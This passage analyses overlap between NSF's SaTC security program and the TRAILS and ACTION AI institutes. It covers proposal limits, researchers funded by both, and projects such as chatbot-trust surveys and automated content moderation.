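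NSF has renewed four of the first five institutes it funded, or five of six if the report about AI4OPT is correct. But this is a small group, and the one institute that lost its funding was the most clearly devoted to trustworthy AI. The renewed institutes mainly serve science, engineering and education, while TRAILS centers its work on law, governance and public participation. TRAILS may also need NIST to contribute again.

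The successful applicants could show many results and a new direction. IAIFI had published more than 300 papers and 200 software packages, and it is adding a fifth university. According to Granted, it plans to use ideas from physics to understand AI, after spending its first five years mostly using AI to advance physics. TRAILS could make a similar case with the tools it has put into use and the outside money its seed projects have attracted. If NSF turned TRAILS down but gave it an extra year to spend its remaining funds, as it did for AI2ES, TRAILS could continue on a smaller scale until about May 2029.

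## Researchers supported by both programs

At least one researcher, Adam Aviv of George Washington University, has had funding from SaTC and TRAILS at the same time. Michelle Mazurek of the University of Maryland, who works with Aviv at TRAILS, has almost certainly received funding from both programs. Several other people at TRAILS have weaker or less certain links to SaTC.

### Why the rules allow it

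Both programs limit how many proposals one person may join, but neither counts proposals to the other program toward its limit. In the 2021 institute competition, a senior researcher could join only one bid, so no senior researcher could be on both the TRAILS and ACTION teams. Anyone on either team could still apply to SaTC.

A person can take part in up to four SaTC 2.0 proposals in any 12 months: two for research, one for education and one in the SEED category. NSF returns a proposal without review if any senior member of the team is over the limit. Proposals under earlier SaTC solicitations don't count toward the limit.

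These limits apply to proposals, not awards, so a researcher could win a four-year SaTC grant, win another a year later and work in an institute throughout. TRAILS seed grants don't count toward either limit, because researchers apply to the institute for them, not to NSF.

NSF relies largely on disclosure to avoid paying twice for the same work. Its general proposal rules, which cover both programs, require senior researchers to list all their current and pending support and the time they have promised to each project. NSF uses this information to check for overlapping projects and for people who have promised more time than they have. It can also return a proposal that largely duplicates another from the same applicant.

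Researchers may hold awards for related projects as long as each award covers different costs. A university could charge a survey of phone users to a SaTC grant and a survey of chatbot users to TRAILS, but it couldn't charge the full cost of one survey to both. NSF also normally pays a senior researcher no more than two months' salary a year across all its grants, so a second award pays mainly for students, staff and research costs.

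### Matching TRAILS members with SaTC investigators

TRAILS's *People* page lists 60 people on the main team, including seven lead faculty and a few administrators, and about 100 affiliates from the four universities and elsewhere. A list of SaTC investigators on CPS-VO, a website for researchers in security and related fields, has more than 300 entries. Judging by the award numbers, the SaTC list dates from around 2022.

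Three of the 60 team members appear on the SaTC list, as does one affiliate.

| Researcher | Role in TRAILS | Project on the SaTC list | Was it SaTC money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Aviv | Team member with seed grants | Security of mobile devices; remote proctoring in schools | Yes |
| Michelle Mazurek | Team member with seed grants | Security in software development | Almost certainly |
| Katie Shilton | Co-PI and leader of a research thrust | Automated content moderation | Uncertain |
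| Jessica Vitak | Affiliate | Privacy and security skills for elementary school children | Yes |

The title of Mazurek's project doesn't include the SaTC label, but its award number, 1801545, comes right before that of a project with the label, so both were probably in the same competition. Vitak's project has the label, but affiliates don't necessarily receive money from TRAILS, so Vitak may have had funding only from SaTC. TRAILS's study of AI literacy also involves young people, but there is no evidence that Vitak works on it.

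The comparison probably misses some people. The SaTC list usually gives one name per award, which leaves out most co-PIs. The large Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, for example, appears only under its leader, Patrick McDaniel. The list also leaves out grants that ended before it was compiled or began afterward. But it includes some awards from other NSF programs, so SaTC may not have paid for a given project on the list. Searching NSF's award database for all 160 or so names would give a better count, though it wouldn't show how much of an institute's money each person receives.

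Tom Goldstein and David Broniatowski, two of TRAILS's research leaders, are not on the list, though either could still have had a SaTC grant, especially as a co-PI. Goldstein studies attacks on machine learning, a central SaTC subject, but other funders have supported that work. Herd (2020), in *$3.1M Award Aims to Prevent Attacks on AI Security Measures*, describes a project he led with money from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency.

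### From phone security to trust in chatbots

Aviv and Mazurek both study how people make decisions about security. In 2019 Aviv received an NSF CAREER award, a grant for professors early in their careers, to study how people protect their mobile devices. For example, Mitchell (2019) writes in *Mobile Device Security Is Key to Digital Future* that people know they should update a compromised password, but many may never have changed their phone's PIN, and Aviv wanted to know why.

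Aviv's other project on the SaTC list is about the security and privacy implications of remote proctoring, in which schools monitor students who take exams elsewhere. Mazurek's project is about how security fits into each stage of software development.

In January 2024 TRAILS gave the two researchers a $150,000 seed grant to study how people judge AI systems. According to TRAILS, Mazurek, who directs the Maryland Cybersecurity Center, sees studying how much people trust AI-generated content as a natural extension of the pair's earlier work. The methods and the interest in human judgment carry over, but the new study has no attacker, so it would have been hard to fund through SaTC.

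The team then studied whether people see trust, risk and fairness as separate things when they think about chatbots. For *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) developed a survey and analyzed the answers in two ways. Factor analysis identifies questions whose answers tend to vary together, which suggests they measure the same underlying attitude. Latent class analysis groups people with similar patterns of answers.

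Someone might, for example, trust a chatbot's facts but think it treats some groups unfairly. A survey with questions only about trust would miss that concern about fairness. The paper's subject was close to TRAILS's central concern, but the researchers presented it at the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security, where the audience came from a field that SaTC supports.

In a later experiment, the same researchers had 254 people in the United States look for problematic, questionable or unfair answers from a chatbot (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*). They wanted to understand how ordinary users judge a chatbot and when they trust it wrongly. The test matters because people who happen to find no problems could trust a chatbot too much, even when it has serious ones.

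Both papers fit the seed project's subject and come from its leaders, so TRAILS probably paid for at least some of the work. No confirmed paper credits both a SaTC grant and TRAILS.

Aviv's two sources of funding overlapped in July 2025, when TRAILS announced another seed grant for Aviv, Mazurek and Jan Tolsdorf, the lead author of both chatbot papers. The team is building open-source software that lets people and organizations test language models for the qualities that matter in their own situation. The software will make tools from the team's earlier TRAILS research available to more people.

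Aviv's new SaTC grant also began that month. NSF is providing $500,000 through June 2028 for research on security and privacy in "enclave communities," which set their own standards for technology. The project starts with ultra-Orthodox Jewish communities that have developed specialized phones and ways to control internet access. The researchers will study what members and the communities' IT staff see as risks, what advice the staff give, and how the communities decide what people can access online.

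The SaTC grant funds work on phones and internet access within particular communities, while the TRAILS grant funds work on tests of language models. Both projects address who gets to decide whether a technology is acceptable, which TRAILS also studies in its work on governance. The SaTC grant's title uses a label that SaTC 2.0 dropped, so Aviv probably applied under the earlier rules, in which case the proposal wouldn't count toward the new limit.

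### A moderation project with uncertain funding

Shilton's project may link SaTC to the people who lead TRAILS. It received $749,987 to improve software that helps moderators enforce the rules of online communities. According to the University of Maryland College of Information's *DASS*, determined rule-breakers can fool such software with coded language, and moderators often struggle to adapt it to their community. The researchers planned to train software on moderators' past decisions and have it explain its suggestions. They also wanted to give community members a way to check that moderators were following the rules.

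*Community-Centered Design of Automated Content Moderation*, a slide for a meeting of SaTC researchers, lists Sarah Gilbert, Shilton, Hal Daumé III and Mazurek as the team. Daumé now directs TRAILS, Shilton and Mazurek are researchers there, and Gilbert, who is at Cornell, is an affiliate. The four were therefore working together before the institute opened.

It is less clear whether SaTC paid for the work. "DASS" stands for Designing Accountable Software Systems, a separate NSF program that most likely funded the project, and the researchers probably also joined SaTC's meeting. SaTC may have contributed too, since the slide and the list of investigators both connect the project with SaTC, and the project deals with people who use coded language to break rules, which fits a security program.

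The same researchers also worked on *Toxicity Detection is NOT all you Need*, in which Cao, Domingo and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI tools meet the needs of volunteer moderators. They looked for existing models that could enforce the rules of three online forums, then tested large language models on the rules of one forum and surveyed moderators about what would help. All six authors now appear on TRAILS's page, two of them as student affiliates.

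Many rules had no suitable model, and the language models did only moderately well or poorly on a significant share of them. A history forum might ban answers without sources, and a tool that detects hateful language wouldn't catch those. The test used models from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better. The advice to start with what moderators need is less likely to become outdated, and Shilton's participatory design group at TRAILS takes the same approach.

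The moderation project ended on April 18, 2025, after overlapping with TRAILS for almost two years. NSF may have canceled the grant. Its awards usually end on the last day of a month, and the agency began canceling grants that April, but the university gives no reason for the date.

### ACTION's leaders

ACTION, the cybersecurity institute, has more leaders who specialize in computer security. Giovanni Vigna of the University of California, Santa Barbara, directs it, and his Santa Barbara colleague Christopher Kruegel serves on the executive committee, according to the ACTION Institute. CITRIS, a University of California research center, reports that Dawn Song leads the Berkeley team. David Wagner, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Bin Yu, also of Berkeley, sit on the executive committee.

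Fernandez, writing for Santa Barbara's news service when the institute opened, also named João Hespanha and Ambuj Singh among Vigna's colleagues there. Fernandez counted more than 20 collaborators at 10 other universities, including Georgia Tech. Wenke Lee, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, could be one of them, but this is unconfirmed.

Vigna, Kruegel, Song, Wagner and Lee are all missing from the SaTC list, but the list leaves out so many people that this is only weak evidence that they lacked SaTC funding. Their fields suggest that they did have it. The AI Institutes' *People Directory Grid* gives Kruegel's specialties as malware, web and network security, and software vulnerabilities, and Song's as deep learning and security, which would make both natural applicants to SaTC.

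The confirmed cases are all at TRAILS, but ACTION probably has more overlap with SaTC because security is its main subject and only one of many at TRAILS. Most of TRAILS's main team works in computer science, information or engineering, but about a dozen members are in fields such as law, education and health, where a SaTC grant is less likely. The difference may be smaller among the institutes' leaders, since some of ACTION's, including Russell and Abbeel, are known mainly for AI research.

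At least one NSF official, Dan Cosley, has almost certainly worked on both programs too. The program for the ACTION Institute's *2026 ACTION Annual Review and Knowledge Expo* (2026) lists "CPO Dan Cosley" among the opening speakers. At NSF, CPO usually means cognizant program officer, the staff member who oversees an award. The December 2024 SaTC 2.0 solicitation lists a Daniel R. Cosley of the Division of Information and Intelligent Systems among its program directors, though he may have left SaTC since then. HigherGov's *AI Institute for Agent-Based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation* shows that the same division made ACTION's award, so the two are almost certainly the same person.
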